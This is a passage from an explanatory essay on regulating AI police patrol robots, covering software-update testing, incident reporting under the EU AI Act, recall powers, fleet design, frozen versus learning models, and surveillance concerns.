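Engineers could get extra evidence most quickly by running the old and new versions on the same million recorded images and examining every case in which they disagree. They could also run the new version on working robots without letting it act on its decisions. Either test would have exposed the fault in Maria's case before anyone was arrested.

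Recordings can't show how people would have responded to a different warning or movement. Engineers need a simulation to test that. In the simulation, they can also cut the power to a whole city or send 200 robots the same request at once. But a simulation contains only the situations its designers thought of. Perlo and colleagues also point to the "reality gap", the persistent difficulty of getting models trained in simulation to behave as intended in the physical world.

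Shared incident reports cost much less and help people recognise a pattern. Suppose the 50 robots in the example are spread evenly over eight cities. Over 60 days, the fleet has an 80% chance of doing harm at least twice, but the chance that at least one of the eight cities will see two or more harms is only 36%. If cities keep their reports to themselves, most will see either no harm or what looks like a freak accident.

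Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, makers must monitor their systems after sale and report serious incidents to the authorities, usually within 15 days. Serious incidents include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a wrongful arrest might qualify even without an injury. The public will see less, because high-risk police systems go into a non-public part of the EU's database.

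Isaacs and colleagues propose that police publish much more. They cite the police in Chula Vista, California, who post the number and types of calls that their drones answer, with maps of the flights. For robots that enforce the law, they suggest publishing the number of citations for each offence and the general areas where the robots took action. To show whether an update caused a problem, the published data would also need to include the software version that produced each report and the share of reports that human reviewers rejected.

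Article 15 of the AI Act also requires makers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to eliminate feedback loops or reduce them as far as possible. The rule might not cover a robot with frozen weights, even if the robot uses its own records to decide where to patrol and keeps returning to the places where it has recorded the most offences.

### Taking robots off the streets

When monitoring reveals a serious fault, someone must have the authority to act on it. European regulators can order a company to withdraw or recall a high-risk system. Isaacs and colleagues want makers to be able to disable or reclaim a police force's robots if the force uses them improperly. This would be a useful sanction, but letting a private company shut down public equipment is also dangerous. A rule could require the maker to get consent from a regulator or court first, unless someone was in immediate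 danger.

Stopping a fleet is easier if the city and the maker settle the conditions beforehand. They could agree, for example, that two similar injuries within 30,000 robot-hours would suspend an update everywhere. Without such a rule, the decision may fall to the people who bought the robots or promised that they would work. Robots should also keep the previous version of their software, so that the service can continue after a bad update.

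Sometimes the previous version has the same fault, as with Waymo's cars on freeways, and the whole fleet has to stop. No law discussed here requires a city to keep enough officers in reserve to cover its essential junctions, and the savings from replacing officers would make it tempting to cut that reserve.

### One design or several?

A uniform fleet produces evidence faster. If a police region split its 50 robots equally between two makes, finding a defect of the kind above would take 120 days instead of 60, and there would be two designs to test. Mechanics and officers would also have to learn two systems, and each fix would apply to only half the robots.

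In a varied fleet, one bad update, stolen key or bankrupt supplier would not affect every robot. This benefit is clearest for failures of service and control. It is much less certain for recognition errors, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

Cities could share one design but separate the parts that an attacker or a network failure could reach. For instance, eight cities might run the same tested model with different keys and servers. This would keep most of the shared evidence and reduce the risk of losing the whole fleet at once, but it would not help a rider whom the model misreads.

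### Frozen or learning?

A frozen model gives testers a fixed version to approve. If 50 robots all received a new model every night, each version would run for only 500 robot-hours on the street. A defect that appears once in 10,000 robot-hours would have about a 5% chance of showing up before the next version arrived. If every robot learned separately, each version would run for ten hours, and the chance would be 0.1%. A city could then learn almost nothing from street trials about the version it was using.

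Frozen models also have a drawback, because streets change. If pale helmets became fashionable in March and the next release came in September, the robots would wrongly warn riders for six months. Perlo and colleagues argue that current robot rules suit continuously learning machines poorly, and propose mandatory testing and certification. A plan approved in advance could allow faster learning, but only for tasks with clear right answers.

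For patrol robots, monthly or quarterly releases would probably provide most of the benefit, because helmet styles change slowly and a robot can keep collecting data while its weights stay fixed.

### Who decides when to update?

A maker that controls all updates can repair every robot quickly. If cities could refuse updates, some would keep a known fault because an official was away or disliked a change to the menus. Three independent optional updates could also leave a fleet with eight combinations of software. If 50 robots were split evenly among them, only about six would run each combination, and the 60-day trial would take more than a year.

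On the other hand, the city sends the robots out and answers to the people they stop. Its council may have approved robots that detect helmets but may not want them to recognise faces after an update. The city may also know that an update tested elsewhere works badly on its streets.

Much of this conflict comes from bundling different kinds of changes into one update. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties start in December 2027, requires makers of connected products to provide security updates separately from new functions where technically feasible. A similar rule for police robots could let security repairs install automatically but require the city's consent for any change in what the robot detects, how certain it must be or how it moves. The maker would have to keep supplying security repairs to cities that refused such changes, at least for a fixed period, because a city that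 would lose those repairs by refusing would have little real choice.

### Should police use patrol robots at all?

Better updates would not satisfy some critics. EFF objects that patrol robots make constant surveillance seem normal and even fun, since people take selfies with them. Knightscope advertised that its robots could log phones and other Wi-Fi devices within nearly 500 feet, including how often each had been there before. At a protest, police could use such a log to work out who took part. Updates that made the robots more accurate at identifying people would also make them better at tracking people.

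Isaacs and colleagues describe a Rhode Island bill that would have prohibited police robots except in narrow circumstances. They propose asking whether people want a robot to do a police task at all before asking which rules it should follow. They also worry about near-perfect enforcement. If robots caught nearly all offenders, a fine could be much too harsh because legislators may have set it on the assumption that police would catch few.

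Supporters can reply that cities could ban the worst uses and keep the useful ones. A robot that reminds riders about helmets doesn't need to log phones, and fixed cameras already watch many junctions. This is reasonable if the limits are built into the hardware. An update can't add a Wi-Fi scanner to a robot built without one, but if the scanner is already there, someone can undo a promise not to use it by changing the software or the policy.

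Relins and Birks take a position between prohibition and regulation. They call for a pause in the operational use of general-purpose AI in policing until there is adequate evidence and an independent national body can decide when it is safe. They also want police to prefer the simplest technology that meets the need. The pause would cover the T2's language model but not its helmet detector. A map with recorded directions could replace much of what the language model does.

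A pause on use could also stop researchers from collecting evidence about the robots. Recorded images, volunteers and silent trials could supply some of it without putting the public at risk, but finding out whether robots reduce offences would require a real deployment with comparison junctions. A short trial in which the robots had no power to punish anyone would be easier to justify than a permanent fleet.

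### Do the rules come too late?

Liu argues that the greatest risk of embodied AI is "governance lag", the gap between how fast it is deployed and how fast institutions notice and respond. Liu writes mainly about jobs, but patrol robots show a similar gap. Hangzhou's squad grew from one robot to 15 in about half a year. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and some older police systems will have until August 2030 to comply.

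Liu would stop counting the delay only when an institution takes substantive action, such as changing an enforceable duty or opening a formal review. A public statement or a preliminary consultation would not be enough. Liu also proposes regular reports on where such machines are in use. Few countries could list their police robots today, let alone the software each robot runs.

The argument has limits. As Liu acknowledges, physical machines spread more slowly than software because someone has to buy, install and maintain them. Early rules can also be wrong. Liu cites the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to control before anyone knows what it will do and hardest to control afterwards. For example, a law written in 2016 for Knightscope's wheeled camera robots might not have covered language models.

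Police robots are easier to govern than most, because the buyers are public bodies. A city can write conditions into the contract now, such as a fingerprint for every version, 30 days' notice of changes in behaviour and the right to share incident reports with other cities. A small city might not get these terms alone, but eight cities that together buy most of a maker's robots probably could.
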